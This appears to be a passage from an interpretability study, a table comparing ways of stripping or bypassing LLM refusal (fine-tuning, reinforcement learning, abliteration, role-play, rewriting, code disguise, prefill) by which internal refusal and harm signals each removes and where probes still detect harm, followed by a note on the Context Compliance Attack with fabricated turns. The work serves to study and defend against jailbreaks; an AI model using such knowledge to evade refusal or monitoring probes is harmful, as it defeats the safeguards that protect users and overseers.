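| Weights: supervised fine-tuning | Refusal; with heavy training, many other abilities | The harm signal, at least after lighter training | Harm in the request or partway through the answer |
| Weights: reinforcement learning | Refusal, and willingness to admit limits | Most abilities; judgement of harm, sometimes weakened | Probably harm in the request |
| Weights: abliteration | The refusal direction | Most abilities; judgement of harm to varying degrees | Probably harm in the request, but little refusal signal |
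| Prompt: role-play | The refusal signal, especially in Llama | The harm signal | Harm in the request and the answer |
| Prompt: rewriting | The harm signal, especially in Llama | Some refusal signal | Harm in the answer |
| Prompt: code disguise | Both signals | Little before the answer begins | A weaker harm signal in the answer |
| History: prefill | The start of the answer | Everything computed from the request | Harm in the request and partway through the answer |

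These experiments did not trace fabricated turns, so the prefill result does not extend to them. A fabricated turn comes before the user's last message, so it can change the activations at that message. In the Context Compliance Attack, the last message may be just "yes", and a probe's result there would depend on how much information the model had carried forward from the invented offer.
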